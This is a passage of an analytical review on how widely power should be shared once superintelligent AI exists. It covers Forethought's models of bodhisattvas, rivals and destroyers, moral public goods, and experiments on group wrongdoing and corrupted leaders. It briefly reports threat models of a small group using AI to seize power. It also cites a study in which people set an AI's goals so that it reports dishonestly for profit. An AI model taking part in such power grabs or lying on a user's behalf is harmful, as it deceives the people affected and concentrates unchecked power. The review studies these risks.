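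Moorhouse added that harm might also grow with the number of people in power. If cruel people with 1% of the power could do 10% of the harm they would do with all of it, sharing power would make that harm nearly certain, whereas a single ruler drawn at random would probably not be cruel. So the variance argument favours sharing power only if good people can do more with a little power than bad people can.

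### Gains from compromise

When people care about different things, even a little power can get each of them much of what they want. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements competing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning outright. If victory is worth 100 to each side and defeat is worth 0, fighting is worth 50 to each on average.

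Tomasik suggests a deal in which the welfarists get rid of 60% of the suffering wild animals but keep some of every species and choose the animals that the ecologists care about least. These might be insects that larger animals don't depend on. If each side considers this guaranteed outcome about 60% as good as total victory, neither should want to fight.

The deal works because each side can satisfy its most important wishes first. Someone who valued each additional share of control more than the last would rather fight. Tomasik's example is a person who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To her, half of the universe's matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so she would prefer a coin toss for everything, which is worth half as much as all of it on average. He thinks such people are rare.

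Sacred values are probably a more common obstacle. Tomasik notes that when people hold something sacred, an offer of money seems to make them less willing to compromise, though they may compromise in return for something else they hold sacred. A government that objects to cooling on principle might refuse money but be more open to a moral concession, such as a binding promise to stop burning fossil fuels.

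Overconfidence can prevent a deal too. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate should cancel some of their opposing spending and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik knew of no organisation that did this, and one of his explanations is that each side overrates its own effectiveness. Two alliances fighting over cooling would have the same problem if each thought it had a 70% chance of winning. Each would then value fighting at 70 and turn down a deal worth 60.

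Even when two sides reach a deal, its terms depend on how strong each side is. A movement with a 10% chance of winning can't expect the same terms as one with a 50% chance, and Tomasik accepts that "might makes right" in such bargains.

### How many powerholders it takes to include a good one

*The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) tries to estimate how many people should share power. Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies how to prepare for superintelligent AI, published it without naming an individual author. The paper credits its main model to MacAskill. It defines the correct values as those its writer would endorse on reflection, so the model doesn't depend on moral realism.

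The model has three kinds of powerholder:

- Bodhisattvas, named after the Buddhist figures who work for the good of all beings, are devoted to the correct values. They want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing lives.
- Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as making copies of themselves or keeping space untouched.
- Easygoers want people in our own galaxy to live well, and don't much care what happens beyond it.

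In one model, somebody auctions off the universe after AI has made it possible to settle space. The easygoers bid up prices nearby, but distant galaxies stay cheap, so the few bodhisattvas and rivals divide those between them. Nearly all the resources are far away, so the value of the future depends on the bodhisattvas' share. The future achieves 40% of its possible value if there are two bodhisattvas and three rivals, and roughly none if there are no bodhisattvas.

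Forethought presents the results as graphs, but we can also derive a formula. Suppose N powerholders are drawn independently from the population, each with probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival.

1. The chance that one powerholder is an easygoer is 1 − p − q, so the chance that all of them are is (1 − p − q)^N.
2. The chance that there is at least one bodhisattva or rival is therefore 1 − (1 − p − q)^N.
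3. Each person who is one or the other has a p/(p + q) chance of being a bodhisattva, so this is the bodhisattvas' average share whenever anybody wants the distant galaxies.
4. The expected share of the possible value is therefore p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, the formula gives an expected value of 0.0001 for a single powerholder, about 0.43 for 10,000 and about 0.50 for a million. At first, doubling the number of powerholders nearly doubles the expected value, because each added person is another chance to include a bodhisattva. Once there are many of both, new rivals offset new bodhisattvas and the value stops rising.

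When power is spread widely, the bodhisattvas hold one ten-thousandth of it but achieve half of the possible value. They can do this only because the easygoers leave them the distant galaxies. If everyone else were a rival, q would equal 1 − p, and the formula would give p however many people shared power. Forethought admits that easygoers might become less common, since people may want more of the universe once they have reflected or satisfied their ordinary wants. If more than about 10% of powerholders were rivals, a few bodhisattvas would no longer achieve much.

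The model also fits some decisions much better than others. It fits the aerosol dispute less well because there is no distant part of the atmosphere to leave to whoever cares most, so nearly everyone with a strong view is a rival to someone else.

### Adding destroyers

Adding powerholders also raises the chance of including someone terrible. Forethought adds a fourth kind of person, the destroyer, to the model, in which the future is worth nothing if even one powerholder is a destroyer. One destroyer might spread through space as fast as possible and start a race that wastes most of the resources there. Another might extort concessions by threatening to set off a physical catastrophe that would destroy the universe.

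If each powerholder has a probability d of being a destroyer, the chance of having none is (1 − d)^N. From this we subtract the chance that everyone is an easygoer, which is now (1 − d − p − q)^N. The expected share becomes p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − d − p − q)^N]. With the same rates for bodhisattvas and rivals as before, the two formulas give:

| Number of powerholders | No destroyers | One person in 100,000 is a destroyer |
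|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.00002 |

With destroyers in the model, the best number of powerholders is about 15,000, which gives an expected share of 0.41. A million powerholders would do worse than one, because a group that large almost certainly includes a destroyer.

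As with the unilateralist's curse, the danger grows with the number of people who can act. But sharing information does not solve this problem, because someone who wants to cause destruction has no reason to stop after learning that everyone else objects.

The fall in the last column also depends entirely on letting anyone act alone. If the million had to approve anything so dangerous by majority vote, a handful of destroyers could not win the vote, and the future would be safer than under one ruler, who has a one in 100,000 chance of being a destroyer. The model therefore supports keeping such abilities out of individual hands, and supports having fewer powerholders only if that is impossible. Forethought thinks it is probably possible, because other powerholders could see the danger coming and refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a commitment they could verify.

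### The guesses behind the range

Forethought concludes that the best number of powerholders is between about 10,000 and a million, if any two of them differ as much as two people chosen at random. It warns that this range depends heavily on guesses.

For example, it estimates how common bodhisattvas are by multiplying three fractions. Between 0.1% and 50% of people might be committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing good. Of those, 10–50% might reflect in the right way, and of those, 1–100% might have started with the right moral intuitions. The result ranges from one person in a million to one in four. Its estimate for destroyers, which it calls a wild guess, is between one in 100 million and one in 10,000.

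Some of these guesses matter more than others. With one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people, the best number of powerholders is about 5,500 if destroyers are as common as Forethought thinks possible, and about 50,000 if they are as rare as it thinks possible. That is a fairly small change for such a large difference in the danger. But if bodhisattvas and rivals are each one in a million and destroyers are one in 100,000, the best number is about 90,000, and even that achieves only 3% of the possible value. Making destroyers less dangerous would then do far more good than finding the right number of powerholders.

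Forethought also considers how powerholders might improve each other's thinking. A dictator could end up surrounded by flatterers who depend on him for everything, so even ten or a hundred equals who disagreed with him might help a lot. A larger group is more likely to include someone who will develop and defend a rare moral view that the others would accept if they understood it. Forethought expects this benefit to run out at around 10,000 people, because at least one person in a group that size would probably have asked an AI system to make the best case for every moral view ever held and to invent new ones.

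Even a million people would be only about one in 8,000 of those now alive. The model gives strong reasons against rule by one person or a dozen, but hardly any for extending power from a million people to everyone. Forethought infers that preventing a small group from using AI to seize power is more important than preventing more diffuse changes, such as growing wealth inequality. But the model leaves out fairness, and Forethought's best guess is that the ideal number is higher than the range suggests. Anyone who shares Pettit's view of domination would also object that a million rulers could still hold the other eight billion people at their mercy.

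### Things that everyone wants a little

Another reason to share power widely is that it can get people to pay for things they all want but none will buy alone. Suppose the twenty governments could set up a fund for farmers in poor countries outside the group. Each government values a dollar of help for those farmers a tenth as much as a dollar spent at home, so none would give anything by itself. But if each agrees to give a dollar, the farmers get twenty dollars, which is worth two dollars to each government and costs it only one.

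If only five governments had power and money, the same agreement would give the farmers five dollars. Each government would value that at fifty cents, less than the dollar it gave up, so none would sign. The agreement is worth signing only if at least ten governments take part. In general, if people value a dollar of the shared good at a fraction m of a dollar spent on themselves, the agreement needs at least 1/m participants.

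Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid. The farmers' fund is a moral public good, something people want to exist for moral reasons even though it doesn't benefit them personally. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) takes the term from Christiano and traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman.

In its main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can use for a private good, such as simulations of themselves, or a shared good, such as civilisations full of happy people. Each person values the private good a thousand times as much as the shared one, and doesn't value anyone else's private good at all. If they act separately, each gets one galaxy's worth of their private good, which we can count as 1. If they all make the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth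 as much, or 1,000, without anyone becoming less selfish.

Other kinds of moral trade can't easily match this. Suppose one person cares about pleasure and another about freedom, and each owns a galaxy. Even if they could make both galaxies almost perfect by both standards, each would get at most two galaxies' worth of value instead of one. To gain a hundredfold this way, a hundred people would need to find a way of life nearly ideal by a hundred different standards. A shared good avoids this difficulty because everyone already values the same thing.

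Forethought compares three ways of dividing $100 trillion in a world of 10 billion people. These people need basics such as food and shelter, and the more they have, the less they value getting more.

| Who controls the money | Basics | Private goods | Shared goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
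| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The model assigns a total value of √x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g to a person with x dollars of basics and y dollars of private goods in a world with g dollars of shared goods. An extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x reaches $400. Beyond that point, a person acting alone gains more from private goods, and a dollar of shared goods is worth almost nothing to them. But if all 10 billion people match each other's contributions, each person's giving up one dollar produces $10 billion of shared goods. This adds 0.05 to each person's total, twice as much as a dollar of private goods would. People then stop buying private goods and cut their basics to $100 each.

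Sharing the money without coordination does not fund the shared goods, which get $0 in both of the first two rows. Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely while keeping a government that can tax people to pay for what they vote for. It warns against a world with millions of independent states, or one where individuals have complete control over their own resources.

How widely to spread power depends on how weak the shared concern is. In the table, people value private goods five billion times as much as shared ones, so at least five billion people have to take part. The article on moral public goods considers ratios of thousands or millions quite plausible and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. *The value of moral diversity* is more sceptical of ratios far above a million, partly because such a weak preference is hard to distinguish from none. If that scepticism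 is right, a million powerholders would be enough. Otherwise, this argument could support giving power to nearly everyone.

### Getting people to pay

Even when everyone would gain from an agreement, each person would gain slightly more if only the others contributed. In the galaxy example, someone who keeps their own galaxy while the rest contribute gets about 1,001 instead of 1,000, but if everyone keeps their own, each gets 1.

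Forethought first hoped that people with advanced AI could solve this by contract, but became doubtful. An obvious idea is a contract that takes effect only if enough people sign. If everybody must sign, one stubborn or confused person can block it, but if only 90% must, people are tempted to leave the signing to others. Forethought modelled a thousand people who each value the shared good 1% as much as their own. When each person weighs these incentives and decides independently, the contract succeeds only about a third of the time.

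Larger groups don't necessarily do better. Among 100 million people who value the shared good only 0.001% as much as their own, each would gain $900 for every dollar paid, but the contract would almost never succeed because one signature is so unlikely to change the outcome. People who could alter their own minds might even deliberately stop caring about the shared good so that nobody would ask them to contribute.

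Taxation avoids these problems by making payment compulsory. But a minority may have to pay for things it doesn't value, and someone must have the power to collect the tax. Nobody can tax the twenty governments, so their farmers' fund would be as hard to enforce as Weitzman's voting rule.

One more way to coordinate would make the distribution of power matter less. If the universe is vast, it may contain a huge number of beings who reason as we do but whom we can never contact. Some philosophers think a person's own choice is evidence about what these others will choose, and that she should take this into account. Forethought points out that a dictator who accepted this might fund shared goods even if she had nobody to bargain with on Earth, because she would treat her own generosity as evidence that countless others were being generous too. But this theory of rational choice is disputed,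 so it would be unwise to give someone absolute power in the hope that she accepts it.

Coordination also has dangers. People who all care about the same thing are easier to threaten, because a blackmailer can pressure them all at once by threatening to harm it. Forethought doubts that this would leave them worse off overall by their own standards. But it could be very bad for people who care mainly about preventing suffering, because they would bear the risk of threats and get less of the benefit.

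People might also agree to fund something worthless or harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. Or they might prefer to cooperate in smaller groups. If people care a hundred times as much about their own nation as about the shared good, cooperating with a billion compatriots is worth ten times as much to them as cooperating with all 10 billion people in the world.

### When sharing power backfires

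The examples so far assume that people never tire of private goods. Forethought thinks this is plausible for the very rich people of the future, who would quickly satisfy their other wants, but it also checked several alternatives. In those, sharing power sometimes reduced spending on shared goods, but coordination never did.

Suppose there are 100 units of wealth. Each person wants one unit for themselves, has no use for more, and values a unit of the shared good at 0.05 of a unit for themselves. A dictator keeps one unit and spends the other 99 on the shared good. If ten people share the wealth, cooperating makes a unit of the shared good worth only 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 to each, so each keeps one unit and they spend the other 90 on the shared good. With thirty people, cooperating makes it worth 1.5, more than a unit for themselves, so they spend all 100 units on it. Ten people therefore spend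 less on the shared good than a dictator does, but thirty spend more than either.

When wants have limits, a dictator often does better than a large group that doesn't coordinate, because one person runs out of selfish uses for a fortune much sooner than ten billion people do. For some other preferences, Forethought found that a group that coordinates does better than a dictator.

People may instead give a fixed fraction of their money to shared causes, in which case neither sharing power nor coordinating would change how much those causes received. Forethought notes that when people learn that certain charities do an enormous amount of good per dollar, they very rarely move money from themselves to charity as a result. Giving a fixed fraction is probably closer to how most people behave today than the assumption behind the table.

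### Who the powerholders would be

All these models treat powerholders as if they were chosen at random, but real ruling groups consist of people who know each other and want similar things. Suppose 10,000 people share power but come from a hundred factions, and everyone in a faction has the same values. There are then only a hundred independent chances of finding a bodhisattva, so the expected value in the version without destroyers falls from 0.43 to about 0.01. Forethought thinks this problem is worst for small groups, such as employees of one AI company who seize power together.

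People who seek power also differ from the average person. In the model, the expected value for a small group is roughly N × p, so if those who seize power are ten times less likely to be bodhisattvas, it is ten times lower. It would be lower still if they were also more likely to be destroyers.

The forum essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that a single ruler might be the least bad option. Its reasoning resembles Bostrom's: if many people had AI that could invent new weapons, only constant surveillance could prevent disaster, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the ultimate power anyway. The writer thinks that powerful people are only modestly worse than average and that a ruler with nothing to fear would improve with time. The writer puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome under a single ruler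 at 1–10%, and would still prefer to slow down or pause AI development if possible.

The essay points out that rulers have usually hurt people for profit or pleasure and seldom from sadism. One commenter objected that being willing to hurt people for a small gain is what makes someone bad. The essay's writer replied that a ruler with superintelligent AI would have nothing left to gain by hurting people. That may be true of money, but less clearly of pleasure or admiration.

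The 1–10% estimate is high even compared with the risks in the destroyer model. If one person in 100,000 is a destroyer, a group of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one, and a group of 10,000 has about a 10% chance. On these numbers, one ruler would be about as dangerous as 1,000 to 10,000 people who could each ruin everything alone. Both figures are guesses, but having a single ruler doesn't seem an obvious way to avoid the danger.

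The essay also concedes that a small group jointly controlling one AI would be safer than a single ruler, because combining several people's wishes would remove most of the risk from any one horrible person. It adds that having the public direct the group would be much better. It therefore objects mainly to giving many people a superintelligence each. A million people could vote on what a single system does without any of them being able to use it alone.

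## Experiments on weakness of will and wrongdoing in groups and in people with power

In the models above, people act on whatever values they have. In practice, people give in to temptation and make excuses. If they do this more when they share power, that is a reason to concentrate it, and if they do it more when they rule alone, a reason to spread it. Groups can also go wrong in a way that individuals can't, because a group can act against its own judgement even when every member follows hers.

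### How a group can be weak-willed

Suppose a council of three must decide whether to fly the aerosol planes. The members agree that the planes should stay on the ground if two things are both true: cooling would cause a serious drought, and shelters could protect people from the heat instead. Otherwise, the planes should fly. The members vote like this:

| Member | Would cooling cause a serious drought? | Could shelters protect people? | Should the planes fly? |
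|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the council's are not. It holds that cooling would cause a drought and that shelters would work. By its own rule, the planes should therefore stay on the ground, but it has also voted to fly them. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Philip Pettit (2003) calls this the discursive dilemma and explains that it generalises a paradox legal scholars had noticed in courts with several judges.

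So far the council is only inconsistent. To be weak-willed, it must also settle on a judgement and then act against it. Suppose the members notice the conflict and resolve, as a council, that the planes ought to stay on the ground. The next day the flight order comes up for a vote. Ben and Carla still think, as individuals, that the planes should fly, so they vote for the order and it passes. The council has now intentionally done one thing when it could have done another that it judged better, which is Davidson's definition of weakness of will, or akrasia. Pettit argues in *Akrasia, collective and individual* that akrasia in groups and in people is similar enough for one to help explain the other.

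The council could avoid the problem by voting only on whether to fly, but then its decisions may not fit the reasons it gives for them. Or it could vote only on the reasons and let the decision follow, but then the planes would stay on the ground although only Ana wants that. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) quotes Pettit's description of the first method as "sacrificing collective rationality for the sake of responsiveness to individuals". Pettit thinks that any group with purposes will face this choice, and that it has to reason as a group to pursue them. But voting on reasons gives power to whoever writes the list of questions. If the chair had asked about the flights but not the drought or the shelters, the planes would have flown.

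*Weakness of Political Will*, a 2024 article in a philosophy journal, argues that people who blame a government's inaction on a "lack of political will" are really accusing it of a kind of akrasia. A parliament that adopts a climate target and then votes down every measure that would meet it seems to be an example. But as with the president who ordered the flights, an outsider can't easily tell weakness from insincerity or a change of mind, especially if an election has replaced half the members.

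The voting example shows that a group can be weak-willed even when none of its members are, but it doesn't show that this happens often. A single ruler can't have the council's problem, though she can still be weak-willed in the ordinary way.

### Why mixed patience leads to reversals

Groups can also go back on their plans because some members are more patient than others. Suppose Max and Nora make every choice jointly and always pick the option with the greatest total value to the two of them. Max is impatient, so he values a benefit next year at 0.5 of what it would be worth to him today. Nora values it at 0.9 of what it would be worth to her today. They can either each have 10 units of a benefit now or each have 12 next year.

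1. If the choice is between now and next year, taking 10 now is worth 10 to each of them, or 20 in total. Waiting is worth 12 × 0.5 = 6 to Max and 12 × 0.9 = 10.8 to Nora, or 16.8 in total. They take the 10.
2. If the same choice lies ten years off, the 10 units are worth 10 × (0.5¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰), or about 3.50 in total. The 12 units a year later are worth 12 × (0.5¹¹ + 0.9¹¹), or about 3.77. They plan to wait for the 12.
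3. When the ten years have passed, they are back in the first situation, so they abandon the plan and take the 10.

This is time inconsistency, since they have reversed their plan without learning anything new. To an observer it would look like weakness of will, but Max always preferred the 10 and Nora always preferred the 12. Ten years ahead, Max hardly cares what happens, so Nora's preferences carry more than 99% of the total weight and they plan to wait. When the time comes, Max would lose 4 by waiting and Nora would gain only 0.8, so they take the 10. They plan to wait whenever the choice is at least three years off, and change the plan after that.

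Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that, under fairly weak conditions, no way of combining their wishes avoids this. Suppose people who differ in patience will all live with the same series of benefits, and the group ranks the possible series on a single scale. If the group always ranks one series above another when everyone prefers it, the ranking can be time-consistent only if the group adopts one member's preferences and ignores those of everyone more or less patient.

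Majority voting escapes the problem in simple cases. Max would vote for the 10 and Nora for the 12 however far off the choice was, so if a third person joined them, the majority would never reverse itself. Votes on longer plans can go in circles, however. Jackson and Yariv's example, with numbers filled in, has three voters. One cares only about this year, one values each year half as much as the year before, and one values all years equally. They must choose between three plans:

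| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Late | 11 | 4 | 16 |
| Early | 12 | 4 | 13 |

Two of the three voters prefer Early to Late, two prefer Late to Steady, and two prefer Steady to Early. As with the cycle over starting, waiting and banning, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

These results slightly favor a single ruler, who doesn't have to combine anyone's preferences. But she avoids reversals only if she is consistent herself, and only by disregarding how patient everyone else is.

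#### Testing it in the laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv had participants act as social planners, choosing between series of benefits for other participants who differed in patience. They used coloured tokens to represent years instead of imposing real delays, because people can save or borrow over time and may be inconsistent to begin with. Each recipient got one cent for a blue token, less for a red one and less again for a grey one. A recipient with a discount factor of 0.9, like Nora, got 1, 0.9 and 0.81 cents. To her, 105 blue tokens were worth 105 cents and 160 red ones were worth 144.

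About three-quarters of the planners were biased towards the present, as Max and Nora are, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Roughly a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also tried to avoid large gaps between recipients.

The planners became inconsistent because they tried to do right by people with different degrees of patience, as the theory predicts. They weren't tempted, since nobody had to wait and the money went to other people. But each planner decided alone and in one sitting, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real committee, whose members can argue and remind each other of past promises, would go back on a plan.

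### Sharing responsibility for harm

People in groups may also behave worse because each feels less responsible for the result. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* by offering people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between taking €10 and saving a healthy young mouse that would otherwise be killed. The participants first watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. Of the 124 who decided alone, 46.0% took the money.

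Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others would choose. Each could take €10 or refuse it. If at least one person in the group took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. Under this rule, 58.6% took the money, and every mouse in every group died. (Laboratories had bred the mice for research and had no use for them, so all of them would have died without the experiment. The participants learned this afterwards.)

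The high death rate in groups was mostly due to the rule that one person choosing the money was enough to kill the group's mice, so it does not by itself show that groups are less moral than individuals. If all eight people had chosen as people did alone, the chance that all of them would refuse the money would have been 0.54⁸, or less than 1%, and more than 99% of the mice would still have died. With the same choices, the mice would have died in about 28% of groups if the rule had required at least five of the eight to choose killing, and in about 0.2% if it had required all eight.

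The experiment is therefore evidence against letting any one member of a group act alone, the rule that also produces the unilateralist's curse. Falk and colleagues didn't test groups that decided by majority vote.

Being in a group did change people's behaviour, however. The less they expected everyone else to refuse, the more likely they were to take the money. If somebody else was going to doom the mice anyway, refusing would cost them €10 and save no mice. Falk and colleagues give the example of Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who hid Enron's losses. He said the company would have found somebody else if he had refused, though he added that this did not excuse him. A government might similarly start cooling the planet because it expects that another would otherwise do so first.

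This excuse should be weaker under majority rule. If the other seven people chose the way people did when deciding alone, one person's choice would decide the mice's fate about 25% of the time under majority rule, compared with about 1% under the experiment's rule. Council members also aren't usually paid for voting yes regardless of the result. But in an election with millions of voters, each vote is very unlikely to matter, so people could use the excuse again.

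The difference between 46.0% and 58.6% is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Falk and colleagues found a larger one when they repeated the experiment with a different choice. People could keep €10 or let €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. Of those who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's €120 donation. When they made the same choice again, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups and by less than one point among people who decided alone. The group members had learned that their donation was lost, so they had less reason to turn down the €10.

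In a third version, people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Only two of thirty groups preserved their donation. Once somebody had destroyed it, 145 of the 153 people who chose later took the money. A few people still refused when they thought it would make no difference, including about 18% of those in the mouse experiment who were certain it wouldn't, but that is too few to protect anything a single person can destroy.

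### Choosing not to know

It is easier for people to do wrong without feeling guilty if they don't know who gets hurt. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber asked participants to choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the plain version, another person got $1 if the participant took the $6, and $5 if the participant took the $5. In another version, the other person's payments might be swapped, which would make $6 the better choice for both. Participants could find out whether the payments were swapped by clicking a button, for free.

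Many people didn't click, and participants were much less generous than in the plain version. Some who had looked generous seem to have wanted only to avoid knowingly being unfair. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) found the same result in a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments of this kind with 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided free information about how their choices affected others.

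The 2007 published version of the wiggle-room experiment also tested shared responsibility. Two people each chose a division, and the unfair one took effect only if both picked it. Either person could have prevented it, but people were more likely to pick it than when they chose alone. So giving each person a veto over harm doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The other person's consent may be enough to make the harm feel acceptable.

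Delegation gives people another way to avoid knowing about wrongdoing done for them. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead set an AI system's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie or watch it do so, fewer than one in five chose full honesty.

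*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* notes that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it. A cabinet that wants to cool the planet might never commission a study of what would happen to another country's monsoon, and none of its members would have a motive to complain. The farmers who depend on that monsoon would have a motive, so they could be given the right to order the study and publish it, even if they don't get a vote on the cooling flights. This wouldn't stop a government that knew about the drought and didn't care, but it would make it harder for a government to use ignorance as an excuse.

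### What power does to leaders

It is hard to learn whether power corrupts by watching real rulers, because corrupt people may be more eager to rule. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided this problem by picking leaders at random, then gave them real money to divide.

Their first experiment had 478 participants from a Swiss business school, of whom 162 became leaders. Each leader could leave the payments as they were, give up a little so that the followers gained more, or take 50 points for herself at a cost of 60 to the followers. Some leaders also had the option of taking 150 at a cost of 180. Some had one follower and some had three, who split the loss between them. The estimated chance that a leader would take money at the followers' expense was:

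| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% said to take money at the followers' expense. The 168 leaders then each made fifteen decisions. Some had one follower and three options throughout. Others gained two more followers after the fifth decision and the most lucrative option after the tenth.

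Among leaders who had said that a responsible leader would not take the money, 47% of those with less power never took it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more. Leaders who scored high on a personality test for honesty behaved better at first, but gaining power affected them about as much as it did everyone else. The effect of power was stronger in leaders with more testosterone.

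As with the president, we can't be sure that these leaders were weak-willed. Either way, asking future leaders what they would do with power is a poor way to find out.

It also isn't clear that power changed the leaders' characters. Those with three followers took only 20 points from each instead of 60 from one, so the harm may have seemed smaller. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to leaders stealing a little from each of many taxpayers. The fourth option also offered three times as much money, and some people who would refuse 50 points might give in for 150. In the second experiment, the estimated probability that a leader would take money in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when she gained followers, which could easily be due to chance, and then to 39% when she gained the lucrative option. This pattern looks at least partly like ordinary temptation.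 Whether the cause was temptation or a change in character may matter little in practice, because removing the option would help in both cases.

#### Later work on power and hormones

Mead et al. (2018) investigated the possible explanation that power makes people more narcissistic, especially if they have high testosterone. They linked higher testosterone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others, according to Dolan (2018) in *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests*. This fits Bendahan and colleagues' result, though the two experiments were different.

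At least one famous finding about power and hormones has failed to replicate. In 2010, Dana Carney and colleagues reported that people who held an expansive posture for a couple of minutes had more testosterone and took more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested this with 200 people in 2015 and found neither effect. Many other experiments have asked people to recall or imagine having power, and participants can often guess what the researchers hope to see. Bendahan and colleagues gave their leaders actual power over other people's pay, so their main result is more convincing than most, but their testosterone result needs independent confirmation.

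The evidence also conflicts on whether good character protects people from the corrupting effects of power. In a 2012 study by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, cited by Bendahan and colleagues, power led to selfishness mainly in people who didn't see being moral as central to who they were. In Bendahan and colleagues' own experiment, honesty gave no such protection. The two studies measured character differently, so both could be right, but it would be unwise to give someone unchecked power because she seems honest.

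#### From students to presidents

Most participants in these experiments were students playing for modest sums. Leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment earned $59 on average, which is good pay for a student but trivial compared with what a head of government could gain or lose. Larger stakes might make people more careful, or they might tempt people who would never cheat for $20.

Other differences between the laboratory and real life also suggest that real leaders might abuse power less in some ways and more in others. The leaders in the laboratory were anonymous and nobody could punish them, whereas a president usually has to think about courts, newspapers and the next election. But the researchers picked leaders at random, while real leaders wanted the job. Real leaders also have years, not an hour, to get used to power and surround themselves with flatterers. The percentages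 are therefore a poor guide to how often a real leader would abuse her position, and the record of actual rulers is a better one.

The comparisons within each experiment are more reliable, because the experimenters randomly chose who got more power. The arithmetic of the mouse experiment would be the same for any eight people who were as likely as the participants to take the money.

None of these experiments compared a single ruler with a group that decided by majority vote. The leaders in Switzerland ruled alone, and every member of the Bonn groups had the power to cause the harm. We have decent evidence that people abuse unchecked power over others, and that they behave worse when any member of a group can trigger the harm, but these results don't show how the same people would have behaved on a council of five.

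### Binding oneself in advance

If people can predict that they will abandon a good decision, they can make it hard to abandon. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Constitutions, treaties and waiting periods can bind groups in a similar way. Jackson and Yariv think that groups whose members differ in patience must either use such devices or accept that they will sometimes reverse their decisions.

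This works best against real weakness of will. A president who thinks her country should wait for more tests, but fears she will lose her nerve in a heatwave, has a good reason to support a law that makes her wait. The law protects her own judgement, so she can hardly complain about it later.

But many such rules bind people who never shared the judgement. Waldron, who defended majority voting, makes this objection to bills of rights that judges enforce against elected parliaments. Ulysses had himself bound because he knew the song would make him mad, but citizens can disagree about rights without being mad. When one side writes its view into a constitution, it binds the other side as well as itself. Jon Elster, who had done much to popularise the comparison with Ulysses, largely came to agree in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000).

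Max and Nora's case shows how easily the two situations can be confused. If they bind themselves to wait for the 12 units, Nora gets her way, although Max has wanted the 10 all along. Yet from outside, they seem to need help keeping to their plan. Whoever sets a waiting period for such decisions also determines the outcome, because Max and Nora will always choose the 12 if they must decide at least three years ahead, but the 10 if they need only two years' notice.

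Nora could try to buy Max's consent. His loss from waiting is ten years away, so today it counts for only 4 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.004, to him. Her gain counts for 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.28, to her. If she gives him 0.1 today, both are better off by their own present standards, and Max freely agrees to the commitment. He will probably regret it in ten years. If Max is a government, the people who regret it will be his successors, who neither agreed to the deal nor received the payment.

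People who bind their successors may also have worse values than their successors will. The United States Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment of that clause until then. Anyone who thinks moral views tend to improve has a strong reason to let commitments expire or to include a way out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, allows a country to leave with three months' notice, which makes it easier for countries to sign but weakens the promise.

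The objection is much less serious when a commitment limits what powerholders may do to other people. In Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, before participants knew who would lead, nearly all of them rejected taking money from followers. A rule against it would have held the leaders to a standard that almost all of them had just endorsed and protected the followers, who had no say. The twenty governments have never agreed about whether to cool the planet, so a permanent ban on cooling would bind many of them to a view they reject.

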